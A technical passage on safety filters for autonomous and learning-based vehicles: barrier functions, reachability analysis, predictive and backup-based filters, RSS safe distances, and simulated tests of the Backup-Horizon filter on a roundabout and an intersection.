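The model leaves out tyre forces, so it is realistic only in gentle turns. With the dimensions that Xu and colleagues use, a modelled car at 50 km/h with its wheels at the 35° limit would corner at almost five times the acceleration of gravity, whereas an ordinary car would slide long before reaching that.

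For a vehicle ahead, a common barrier is a time headway:

h = D − 1.8·v

D is the gap in metres and v is in metres per second. The 2016 paper takes the 1.8 seconds from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. With no limit on braking, its simulated car kept this headway but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. The paper therefore derives two further barriers from the distances the two vehicles need to stop. With these, the car started braking earlier and stayed within a limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

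For lane edges, the paper allows the centre of the car to drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane, which is the room a six-foot-wide car has in a twelve-foot lane. A barrier on position alone would respond too late, so the paper subtracts the distance needed to stop the drift:

h = 0.9 − y − w²/(2·a_max)

In this formula, y is the car's offset towards the edge it is approaching, w is its sideways speed, and a_max is the maximum sideways acceleration allowed, 0.3 times gravity. A car drifting at 1 m/s needs 17 centimetres to stop the drift, so its margin is zero when it is 73 centimetres off centre.

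### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and must stop at least 2 metres short. At full braking it needs v²/12 metres to stop, so the natural barrier is

h = D − 2 − v²/12 = 15 − 2 − 8.33 = 4.67

The distance D shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so

ḣ = −v − v·u/6

With α = 1, the barrier condition is −10 − (10/6)·u ≥ −4.67, which gives u ≤ −3.2, so the car must brake at 3.2 m/s² or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at 3.2 m/s². If the policy outputs braking at 4 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged.

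For any speed above zero, the condition is

u ≤ −6 + 6·α·h/v

The barrier condition requires braking at exactly 6 m/s² when h = 0 and less when h is positive. The brakes can therefore always meet the condition from inside the safe set, which makes h a valid barrier. Outside the set, the condition would require more than 6 m/s², so this car could not recover in the way the theory guarantees for a car with spare braking capacity.

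If the policy never brakes, the filter's braking rises from 3.2 to about 4.4 m/s² after 1.4 seconds and then eases. The car then slowly approaches the 2-metre line without crossing it.

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. If the policy holds a steady 10 m/s, the filter first intervenes 30.3 metres from the obstacle with α = 0.5, 20.3 metres away with α = 1, and 12.3 metres away with α = 5. All three values are safe in this model, but α = 0.5 makes the car hesitant and α = 5 leaves the least room for errors in the model.

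### When braking does not affect the margin directly

It would seem simpler to leave the stopping distance out and use

h = D − 2

The difficulty is that ḣ is then −v, which does not contain the acceleration. Braking does not immediately change how fast the distance shrinks, because it must first change the speed. The control appears only in the second derivative, ḧ = −u, so this barrier has relative degree two, whereas the barrier with the stopping distance has relative degree one. In the bicycle model, steering also affects position with a delay, and Xu and Alrifaee found that their barriers for road edges have relative degree two as well.

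High-order barriers handle this by applying the same idea twice:

ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁·h

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂·ψ₁ ≥ 0

The filter enforces the second line, which contains the control. By the calculation above, this keeps ψ₁ non-negative, which keeps h non-negative, provided both are non-negative at the start.

In the braking example h is 13, and with both rates equal to 1, ψ₁ is −10 + 13 = 3, so the car starts in an acceptable state. The condition is then

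ψ₂ = ḧ + 2·ḣ + h = −u − 20 + 13 ≥ 0

which requires u ≤ −7. The brakes can supply only 6, so the quadratic program has no solution. Yet the car needs only 8.3 of its 13 metres to stop. The road and the brakes are the same as before, and only the choice of barrier has made the problem insoluble.

Raising both rates to 2 postpones the failure. The condition then lets the car hold its speed until it is 10 metres from the 2-metre line, but about half a second later the car must brake at 7.4 m/s².

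The underlying problem is that a constant α₁ makes the required distance proportional to the car's speed, although stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. When ψ₁ is zero, the condition requires braking at α₁·v. For a car travelling at up to 10 m/s, the brakes can always supply this only if α₁ is at most 0.6. But Ames and colleagues show that α₁ must also suit the starting state, which here requires a value of at least 10/13, or about 0.77, so no constant α₁ meets both conditions. With α₁ = 0.6, the filter would be safe only for cars that have at least 16.7 metres available at 10 m/s, twice the distance they need to stop.

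Replacing α₁·h with a curved function can recover the lost distance. Choosing √(12h) gives v ≤ √(12h), which is equivalent to the braking barrier. But the slope of √(12h) is infinite at h = 0, which the usual definition of a class K function for high-order barriers excludes. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example of a system for which no candidate function can both keep the output within the desired margin and meet the definition of a high-order barrier.

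### The truncated Taylor barrier

High-order barriers need one class K function for each derivative, and the designer must tune them all. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2025) proposes the truncated Taylor barrier, which needs only one. *TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) develops the theory further and tests the barrier on a chain of masses and springs with relative degree six, for which a standard high-order barrier would need six functions.

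The idea is to predict the margin a short time ahead and apply the discrete condition to the prediction. For relative degree two, the prediction covers two control steps, because the present control first affects the position after two. If T is the length of those two steps, the condition is

T·ḣ + (T²/2)·ḧ + κ·h + R ≥ 0

The first two terms begin a Taylor series for the change in h, and R is the remainder. The exact value of R is unknown, so the filter estimates a worst-case value from the control limits and the last measured second derivative. The proof applies only if this estimate is a true lower bound on R.

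A single function is easier to tune, but it does not cure the fault in the braking example. With steps of 0.1 seconds, T is 0.2. With κ = 0.2 and a speed of 10 m/s, and leaving out the small remainder, the condition for h = D − 2 is

−2 − 0.02·u + 0.2·h ≥ 0, or u ≤ 10·(h − 10)

With 10 metres left, the car may hold its speed. One step later it has 9 metres left, and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². Full braking at that moment would still stop the car in 8.3 metres.

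Xu and colleagues describe this failure for one-step conditions generally, using the same example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The condition permits a high speed while the margin is large and requires braking only once the margin is small, when the car may no longer be able to stop. The Taylor formula also overstates the effect of the brakes in their step-by-step model. The formula assumes that the present acceleration changes the position during both steps, but in the model it does so only during the second, so the true effect is half as large. Filters built on backup manoeuvres avoid the problem by predicting the car's motion until it stops.

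### Between two decisions

The proof of forward invariance assumes that ḣ ≥ −α·h at every instant, but a real filter calculates a control and holds it for a fixed period before recalculating. If ḣ stays at its lowest permitted value from the start of a period Δt, the margin falls from h to (1 − α·Δt)·h, so α·Δt must not exceed 1. At ten decisions per second, α can be at most 10.

Even then, the margin can change faster than the filter calculated. Suppose the car in the braking example is moving forward at 1 m/s with h = 0.15 and α = 10. The condition permits it to accelerate at 3 m/s², which should use up the margin in exactly 0.1 seconds. But the speed rises during that time, so the margin ends at −0.02 and the car will overshoot the 2-metre line by 2 centimetres even at full braking. An extra margin of a few centimetres would absorb this error.

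Li and colleagues train a network to predict the errors caused by the time steps and by inaccuracies in the vehicle model, and add the prediction to their high-order barrier condition. This may make the filter more accurate on average, but a guarantee would require a proven limit on the remaining error.

Errors in the vehicle model can be much larger than those from sampling. Alan and colleagues tested their truck by sending it recorded data from a lead vehicle that brakes hard. The filter kept the required distance in simulation but repeatedly failed to on the real truck. The brakes responded late, and the actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². The team then redesigned the filter to tolerate errors of up to 4.5 m/s², and the truck braked early enough to keep its distance.

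### The price of treating cars as circles

The distance between two circles is the distance between their centres minus the two radii, which is simple to calculate and differentiate. The distance between two rectangles is harder to work with, because the closest points jump from corner to corner as the cars turn.

A circle fits a car badly, however. Xu and colleagues simulate cars 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide. A single circle around such a car is 5 metres across, so cars in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes could never pass each other. The smallest ellipse around the car fits better but is still 2.8 metres wide.

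Xu and Alrifaee instead cover each car with several smaller circles and use the smallest gap between a circle on one car and a circle on the other. Using three circles per car reduces the width to about 2.5 metres, and using five reduces it to 2.2, but the number of gaps to check for each pair of cars rises to 9 with three circles and 25 with five.

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying different one-step filters to the actions of the same ten unsafe policies in 60 one-minute runs on the simulated roundabout and intersection.

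| One-step filter | Collisions per km |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 |
| Exact rectangles, simplified lane edges | 1.22 |
| Exact rectangles and lane edges | 0.61 |
| Circles between vehicles, exact lane edges | 0.47 |
| Smoothed estimate of the distance between shapes | 0.38 |
| Exact distance between convex shapes | 0.25 |

More accurate shapes did not reliably reduce collisions, and the filter with circles did better than one with exact rectangles. The circles' extra width may have made cars brake sooner, but the filters also differed in their tuning and in how they divided responsibility between two cars. Every collision followed a step at which the quadratic program had no solution. The filters had to relax their constraints for this reason in 18% to 59% of steps, depending on the filter.

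The team also compared exact rectangles with rounded capsules in a filter that looks ahead until the cars can stop. Neither version had a collision, but the capsule version braked in an emergency about twice as often. So in these tests, the short look-ahead caused the collisions, and the cruder capsule shapes made driving less smooth.

### Barriers that a network learns

For one car and one obstacle, the right barrier follows from the formula for stopping distance. According to Xu and colleagues, no general method produces a valid barrier when the controls have limits. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to represent the barrier function h.

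In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) assume that the learner is given neither the safe set nor a model of how the system moves. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. One network learns h from these labels, while several others learn to predict the next state. A planner then simulates many action sequences and discards those that break the barrier condition, which here applies to the average predicted value of h. They use this condition to derive an upper limit on the probability that the system leaves the set within a given number of steps.

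That limit applies to the set where the learned h is non-negative, which Kaypak and colleagues call an approximation of the true safe set. If the network gives a positive value to a state in which the car is touching a cyclist, the car can stay in the learned set and still hit the cyclist. The condition must also hold for the real system, but the planner can check it only against the learned predictions.

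A network that classifies every state correctly may still not be a valid barrier. If it is trained only to separate states that are currently too close to the obstacle from those that are not, it could learn h = D − 2, which separates them correctly but can leave the filter without a solution. A function whose non-negative values mark out a safe set is therefore only a candidate barrier until someone shows that every state in the set has an available control that satisfies the condition.

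The condition can hold at every tested state and still fail between them. If there is a known limit on how quickly the functions in the condition can change, a computer can rule this out by checking a fine grid with enough margin to cover the gaps. A grid over distance and speed alone, with a thousand levels of each, has a million points and is easy to check. A grid over the full traffic state of a left turn would be far too large. Xu and colleagues mention learned barriers that coordinate more than a thousand vehicles or robots at once, but nobody has verified these barriers.

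Ames and colleagues describe an alternative that produces a proof along with the barrier. A computer searches for a polynomial h and tries to write each expression that must be nonnegative as a sum of squares. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the computer alternates between two groups of unknowns, fixing one while it solves for the other. Researchers have used this method to find barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. However, it requires a polynomial model, and the bicycle model contains sines and tangents. A designer would first have to replace these with polynomials, and the proof would then apply to the polynomial model rather than the original.

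## Safety filters that always keep a way to stop

A one-step barrier filter can lead a car into a state where no permitted control exists, as the truncated Taylor barrier did in the braking example. The car can still brake as hard as possible, but the proof of forward invariance no longer applies. Xu and colleagues mention two earlier filters for connected cars whose guarantees assume that the program can be solved at every step. One of them orders an emergency stop when it finds no solution, but there is no proof that the car will stop in time.

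These filters lack recursive feasibility. A filter is recursively feasible if finding a permitted control at one step guarantees that it will find one at every later step. A recursively feasible filter has to keep the car out of states in which a collision is unavoidable. Some methods of identifying those states do nearly all the computing before the drive, while others do it again at every step. This difference largely determines how much traffic they can handle.

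### Mapping every safe state in advance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis starts with all the states that break a constraint, adds every state from which the car cannot avoid them, and continues until the set stops growing. The states outside this set form the largest safe set that the model allows. For one car and a stationary obstacle, these are the states with D − 2 ≥ v²/12, the same set that the stopping-distance barrier describes. The analysis can also treat other vehicles as opponents that always choose the worst action within stated limits.

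Using the finished map takes little computation, because the filter only looks up a value. Most of the computation goes into building the map, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The usual method calculates a value at every point of a grid over the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes.

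The bicycle model uses five variables for one car, so two cars need ten, and a grid with 100 values per variable would have 10²⁰ points. Describing one car's position and heading relative to the other's removes three variables, but seven are still too many, and a junction has more than two cars.

Researchers are trying to get around this limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, replaced the grid with a neural network for an eight-variable car model. The network also takes as inputs the shape of the nearby track boundary, the road friction and the size of possible disturbances, so one network covers many conditions. Used as a filter on a full-size vehicle, it kept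 the vehicle between the boundaries in every session, even with adversarial driving commands and accelerations close to 1 g. The test is impressive, but the constraint covered only the edges of the course, not other traffic.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter never builds the map. At each step, it looks for a complete plan that begins as close as possible to the nominal action and ends somewhere safe:

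minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖²

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, T − 1, and x_T ∈ S_f

Here f is the model of the car, g ≤ 0 stands for all the constraints, and T is the number of steps in the plan. S_f is the terminal safe set, the states in which a simple controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. S_f can be very small. Often it only needs to include states in which the car is stopped in its lane, provided that nobody drives into the car.

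The terminal set provides recursive feasibility. Suppose the filter has found a plan that brings the car to a standstill in 24 steps. The car carries out the first control. If the model is accurate, the other 23 controls followed by one step of standing still form a valid plan at the next step, so the filter always has a valid plan even if it doesn't find a better one.

Keeping a way to stop makes the filter's optimisation problem much larger. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 24 time steps of 0.1 s to stop. The filter must choose an acceleration and a steering rate for each step, which makes 48 values instead of two. With a nonlinear car model the problem is also nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a solution even when one exists.

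Keeping the previous plan is therefore useful in practice as well as in the proof. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) allows more general terminal sets, for which the problem can become unsolvable one step after the filter solved it. The system then follows the remaining steps of the last valid plan until it reaches the terminal set. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a way to recover after an unexpected disturbance causes a constraint violation.

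### Checking a fixed backup manoeuvre

The filter has far less to compute if the designer chooses the backup manoeuvre in advance. Model predictive shielding uses such a manoeuvre, for example full braking. It simulates one step of the policy's action followed by the backup. If the whole trajectory stays safe and ends in a safe terminal state, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the car starts the backup immediately.

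In the braking example, the shield allows the car to hold 10 m/s when it has 10 metres left before the 2-metre line, because after that step it would have 9 metres left and need 8.84 to stop. (The stopping distance would be 8.33 metres in continuous time, but the model that Xu and colleagues use keeps each speed for a tenth of a second.) At the next step, holding the speed would leave only 8 metres, so the shield applies full braking and the car stops 16 centimetres short of the line. The car is safe, but its braking jumps from zero to 6 m/s² in one step.

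A backup control barrier function avoids the jump. Its barrier is the smallest safety margin the car would have at any time during the backup manoeuvre. A quadratic program then considers the controls that satisfy the barrier condition along that manoeuvre and finds the one closest to the nominal action. The car may never perform the backup. In the continuous-time version, the condition applies at every instant of the manoeuvre, but practical filters enforce it only at selected instants.

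*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness that these two methods share. Both judge the policy's action by whether the backup is safe now or one step later, but the policy's own path may be safe even when the backup isn't. A method called gatekeeper tests many switching times to find the longest period for which the car can follow the policy and still switch safely to the backup. Shielding tests only the earliest of these times, so gatekeeper accepts every action that shielding accepts and sometimes others.

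The team compared the three methods on a simulated five-lane road. The policy stayed in a clear lane, and the backup was to move to another empty lane by crossing one with a moving car in it. That car often made the backup unsafe, although the policy had no reason to change lanes. Gatekeeper left the policy in control 100% of the time, compared with 67.5% for shielding and 60.8% for the backup barrier function. Their average computing times were 3.6, 2.6 and 27.9 milliseconds, respectively.

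In another test, a robot had to travel along a corridor while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly swept through it. The robot's backup was to retreat into a side pocket. With shielding or the backup barrier, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then completed the trip.

These averages come from only five trials per scenario, and gatekeeper's advantage depends on long predictions. On the road, it predicted up to 6 seconds ahead along the policy's path and another 3 seconds along the backup. In the corridor, the two periods totaled 22 seconds. This works with an obstacle that moves at a constant 3 m/s, but no one can predict a human driver that far ahead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of backup also matters a great deal. Braking in the car's own lane would have been a more natural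 backup on this road and might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

### Allowing for what other drivers may do

The safety of a backup manoeuvre depends on how well the car predicts what other road users will do. Set-based verification replaces the single predicted path for each road user with the set of all positions they could reach. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) include every movement that traffic rules allow. Their method checks that the car's intended trajectory avoids all of these sets and computes a fallback for when it does not. This guarantees legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as other road users obey the rules.

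The check has to happen during the drive. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that no two traffic situations are the same and that nobody could verify them all in advance. The fallback does not have to end in a standstill. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies such checks to driving decisions made by a language model, gives the example that on a motorway the car can end the manoeuvre by switching to a provably correct cruise controller.

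The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly. If the car may brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the set is 3 metres long after one second and 27 metres long after three. A gentler fallback takes longer, so it must avoid larger sets. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 2.3 seconds at 6 m/s², by which time the set is 16 metres long. At 4 m/s² it takes 3.5 seconds, and the set grows to 36 metres. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off, in which gentler braking is more comfortable but the fallback is needed more often, and uses 4 m/s².

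According to a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2020), the verification method developed by Pek, Manzinger and colleagues did not worsen the car's driving in simulations modelled on everyday traffic. This claim comes from the developers, and the result must depend on how dense the traffic was. A verifier may reject some safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The wider the assumed sets, the more safe actions it rejects.

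Safe-distance rules reduce the prediction to a formula. The best known are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides. Nothing it does can stop those cars from hitting it, so RSS requires only that the car never cause an accident, rather than that it be absolutely safe.

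For a car following another at speed v_r, with the front car at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rule considers reasonable. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and accelerates at a_acc in the meantime, then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

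Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a_acc is 3 m/s², b_min is 6 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 15.0 metres.

When the actual distance falls below this value, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car uses induction over time, much like the argument for a predictive filter. Each period of danger ends with either a safe distance or a standstill, and neither leads to a collision as long as the front car does not reverse. Each nearby car adds a limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all, so the calculation stays simple in heavy traffic.

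The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car would have needed a gap of 17.4 metres and, in the worst case, hits the front car at about 19 km/h. A higher b_max prevents this but makes the rear car keep a longer distance. With no upper limit on braking, the safe distance rises to 27 metres, the same as for a stationary car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since these define what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

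In an open-source RSS library, the values also have to be the same for every vehicle. In the example, a car guaranteed not to accelerate during the response time could safely follow at 11 metres. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* rules this out because the surrounding vehicles have no information about the car's plans and would classify the distance as too short.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine what happens when the values are uncertain. On a wet road, b_min might be 4 m/s² instead of 6, which raises the safe distance in the example from 15 to 25 metres. A car that allows for the worst road, tyres and brakes may have to keep far more distance than traffic permits. The hardest case is when conditions change during the manoeuvre, for instance when a braking car reaches a patch of ice. Koopman and colleagues conclude that in some situations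 no guarantee is possible.

### The Backup-Horizon barrier

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published the Backup-Horizon control barrier function, a filter that combines the fixed backup of shielding with the small corrections of a barrier function. Its backup is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops, while steering back towards the centre of its route.

At each step, the filter predicts this manoeuvre for the car and its neighbours until all of them have stopped. At 50 km/h, 26 steps are always enough. For every pair of cars and every lane edge, it then calculates the safety margin at each predicted position and takes the smallest. This is the backup value B. If B is zero or more, the cars would keep every required clearance by braking now. The filter's condition limits how fast B may shrink:

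B(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(xₖ), with 0 < λ ≤ 1

This is the ordinary discrete barrier condition, applied to the smallest future margin instead of the present one.

A car travelling at 10 m/s with 10 metres left needs 8.84 metres to stop, so B is 1.16 metres. With λ = 0.5, B may fall no lower than 0.58 metres by the next step. Holding the speed would reduce it to 0.16 metres, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s². At this point, the Taylor condition and the shield both let the car continue at full speed.

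If the car brakes fully, it begins the manoeuvre that the filter has already predicted, and B stays at 1.16. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, which makes the filter recursively feasible. It also satisfies the conditions for all the other cars and lane edges at the same time, so the constraints can never conflict.

The designer doesn't need to construct a terminal set, because the backup brings the car to a standstill within a known number of steps. The filter also chooses only the current acceleration and steering rate, since the backup determines all later inputs. With λ = 1, the condition is the same as the shield's test, but when a car fails it, the filter makes the smallest sufficient correction instead of switching straight to full braking.

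Two cars share one margin, but each must choose its control without knowing what the other will do. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step, so both cars can calculate both braking manoeuvres. For each future instant, they subtract the gap that the condition requires from the gap between their predicted positions, and divide the remainder between them. Each car may come closer to the other than its braking manoeuvre would bring it, but only by up to its own share.

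The approaching car gets the larger share of the permitted decrease. If one car follows another with 20 metres between their centres, the formula assigns 84% to the rear car and 16% to the front one. With B at 1 metre and λ = 0.5, half a metre is available at the tightest instant, so the rear car may use 42 centimetres and the front car 8. Both cars measure their movements along the same fixed direction, so together they never use more than the half metre. An earlier method gave each car half the permitted decrease and measured its distance to the other's braking manoeuvre. That method is exact in continuous time, but over a finite step it does not limit the distance between two cars that both depart from their predictions.

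The closest permitted control is hard to compute because the exact conditions are nonconvex. The filter therefore solves a quadratic program with linear approximations and checks the answer against the exact conditions. If the answer fails, the filter adds the violated conditions and tries again, up to three times. If no answer passes, the car carries out the backup. An ordinary filter also tends to brake when its program fails, but the proof for this filter covers the braking.

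### Sixty runs with ten unsafe policies

Xu and colleagues tested the backup-based filters in the same 60 runs as the one-step filters, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. A run lost its guarantee if, at any step, the predicted braking would have violated a required clearance. The fallback column shows the share of steps at which a car had to switch to the backup.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks | Computing time per step |
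|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – | 5 to 16 ms |
| Backup barrier, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 0.33% | 15.5 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, split in half | 0 | 4 of 60 | 0.47% | 14.2 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.57% | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, one central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 0.74% | 80.6 ms |
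| Backup-Horizon, capsule shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 0.69% | 9.0 ms |
| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 of 60 | 0.33% | 12.6 ms |

Every filter that checked a backup prevented all collisions, even with capsule shapes. The one-step filters all allowed some collisions, even with exact rectangles, so the collisions resulted from the short look-ahead rather than the geometry.

Two filters sometimes lost the guarantee without a collision, and both divided the shared margin in half. In the worst case, braking as predicted would have left 1.21 metres less than the required clearance. By luck, the policies did something safer than the predicted braking.

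Shielding kept its guarantee but used the backup about 20 times as often as the Backup-Horizon filter. This hardly affected traffic flow: 1.18 cars per second reached their exits with shielding and 1.20 with the Backup-Horizon filter. Without any filter, only 0.87 did, because crashed cars never reached their exits. The value of λ also mattered little. The Backup-Horizon filter prevented all collisions at every value from 0.1 to 1, and traffic flow dropped noticeably only at 0.1, to 1.02 cars per second.

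A central computer that controlled all the cars was no safer and took much longer to compute its decisions. In a separate test with up to 50 cars on the roundabout, it needed more than the tenth of a second available between decisions once there were 20 or more cars. With one filter per car, the average computing time rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds, because cars in dense traffic drive slowly and have few others within reach. These times assume that every car has its own processor.

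The 60 runs amount to 14 hours of driving, far too little to establish a low crash rate by counting crashes. The proof is the reason to expect no collisions, and the simulated results were bound to match it because the simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filter uses to predict their motion. The test shows that the program does what the theory requires and how much each filter interferes, but not how well the filter would work on a real car whose brakes respond late, as they did on the truck that Alan and colleagues tested.

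### The recorded roundabout

For a comparison with human drivers, the team used drone recordings of 1,264 cars and vans that drove a total of 115 km on the same roundabout. They replaced every recorded vehicle with a simulated one of the same size that started at the same time and speed and followed the same route. The team had trained the policies further on this roundabout with the filter running.

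No vehicle collided or touched the edge of its lane, and the guarantee held at every step. The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. About 90% of the time saved came before the cars entered the ring. Of the human drivers, 13.8% had stopped before entering, compared with 2.0% of the simulated cars.

The ride was rougher than with human drivers. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high (3.66 against 0.94 m/s³), because neither the reward nor the filter discourages it. Driving 115 km without a collision would be weak evidence of safety on its own, because human drivers go much farther than that between crashes.

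The simulated cars saved time by entering gaps that human drivers don't take. The team estimated how many seconds away a car in the ring had to be for an entering car to have a 50% chance of going first. The estimate was 3.89 seconds for human drivers and 1.39 seconds for the filtered policies.

In one case, a simulated car entered the ring just ahead of another car, which had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The human driver in the recording had waited 5.4 seconds for that car and two more behind it. Cars in the ring have the right of way, but the filter has no such rule and permits any entry it can prove collision-free, so a drive without collisions can still be unlawful. RSS includes the principle that right of way is given, not taken. Under the legal safety of Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, the entering car would have to allow for a driver in the ring who lawfully keeps going, so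 it would probably have had to wait.

The filter could accept such small gaps because every vehicle was connected and cooperative. Each knew where the others were going and was bound to respect its share of the common margin. A human driver in the ring is not bound in this way, and if that driver looks away for a second, the calculation that permitted the entry is wrong. Xu and colleagues leave traffic that includes human drivers and tests on physical vehicles to future work.

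They also used only parts of the recordings without pedestrians or cyclists. A pedestrian does not broadcast a route and may step off the kerb even when every car is braking as predicted. To include pedestrians, the filter would have to replace each one's predicted path with all the places that person could reach before the car stops. At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, a pedestrian can cover 3.5 metres, the full width of a lane, in the 2.3 seconds a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. A filter that guarded against every reachable position would slow the car beside every occupied pavement.

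## Keeping exploration safe while the policy is still learning

A good safety filter works with any policy, including one that has just started to learn, so it can run during training and let the policy try new actions without causing collisions. The benefit depends on where the training takes place.

### When a crash in training matters

Most driving policies learn in a simulator, which can simply be reset after a crash. Crashes can even help the policy learn. The Gigaflow team kept its simulated traffic dangerous on purpose, and Krasowski and colleagues concede that a learner may understand its surroundings better after trying unsafe actions. On this view, safe exploration is rarely necessary, because a developer can train the policy in simulation, stop the learning and then add a safety filter.

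Others expect to need it often, because policies get worse when their surroundings change. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, every unfiltered policy collided on the map it had not trained on. They argue that such a policy should keep learning there, but that collisions meanwhile are unacceptable in real operation. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, make a similar point about machines in general: real hardware would break before the learner found a good policy.

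The disagreement is partly about what a simulator can reproduce. A developer with a map of a new junction can simulate it and let the policy crash in simulation first. A filter whose assumptions hold also keeps the car safe at the new junction without further training, so the policy only has to learn to drive efficiently. Learning on the real car matters most for things the simulator gets wrong, such as how quickly the brakes respond or how local drivers behave, but the filter's model is likely to get the same things wrong.

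Crashes can also limit the training data, even in a simulator, because a collision usually ends the episode and a policy that crashes early seldom gathers data from the rest of the route. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, trained motorway policies on recorded German traffic, with and without a barrier filter. The filtered policy had no accidents during training and ended up reaching its goal slightly more often. The unfiltered one still collided in about 5% of episodes. According to Wang, the filtered policy did better because it could learn to reach the goal without having to learn about safety at the same time.

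### Masking, replacement and projection

In the earlier example, a car travels at 10 m/s, 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. The barrier filter required it to brake at 3.2 m/s² or more, and its brakes can supply up to 6 m/s². If an untrained policy picks accelerations uniformly at random between −6 and 3 m/s², about 69% of its choices are unsafe.

Action replacement swaps each unsafe action for full braking, as model predictive shielding does, or for a random safe action. Action projection, which barrier filters use, changes the unsafe action to braking at exactly 3.2 m/s². Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy assigns probabilities of 10% to full braking, 20% to braking at 4 m/s², 30% to holding its speed and 40% to accelerating, the mask removes the last two and scales the first two up to 33% and 67%.

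The method affects what experience the policy learns from. With projection, 69% of the car's actions are exactly −3.2 m/s², so much of the experience comes from the edge of the safe range and little from its interior. A fixed fallback similarly concentrates experience on full braking, whereas random replacement spreads it evenly over the safe range.

Masking doesn't distort exploration like this, but it requires knowing every safe action, while replacement requires knowing only one. Masking is also awkward when actions are continuous. For that case, Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple version that shrinks the full range of actions to a safe range with the same centre. In the braking example, the centre of the full range is −1.5 m/s², which is unsafe, so no such safe range exists.

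Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered learners still committed some after training had settled. The filtered learners also started with higher rewards and learned about as fast or faster.

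On the drone, replacement gave the highest average reward and relied least on the safety mechanism. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Projection also moved actions only as far as the edge of the safe set, which tended to leave few safe actions for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

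Neither task involves traffic, and the team could compute the safe set beforehand in both. In one driving study they surveyed, on adaptive cruise control, the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

### Which action the learner should record

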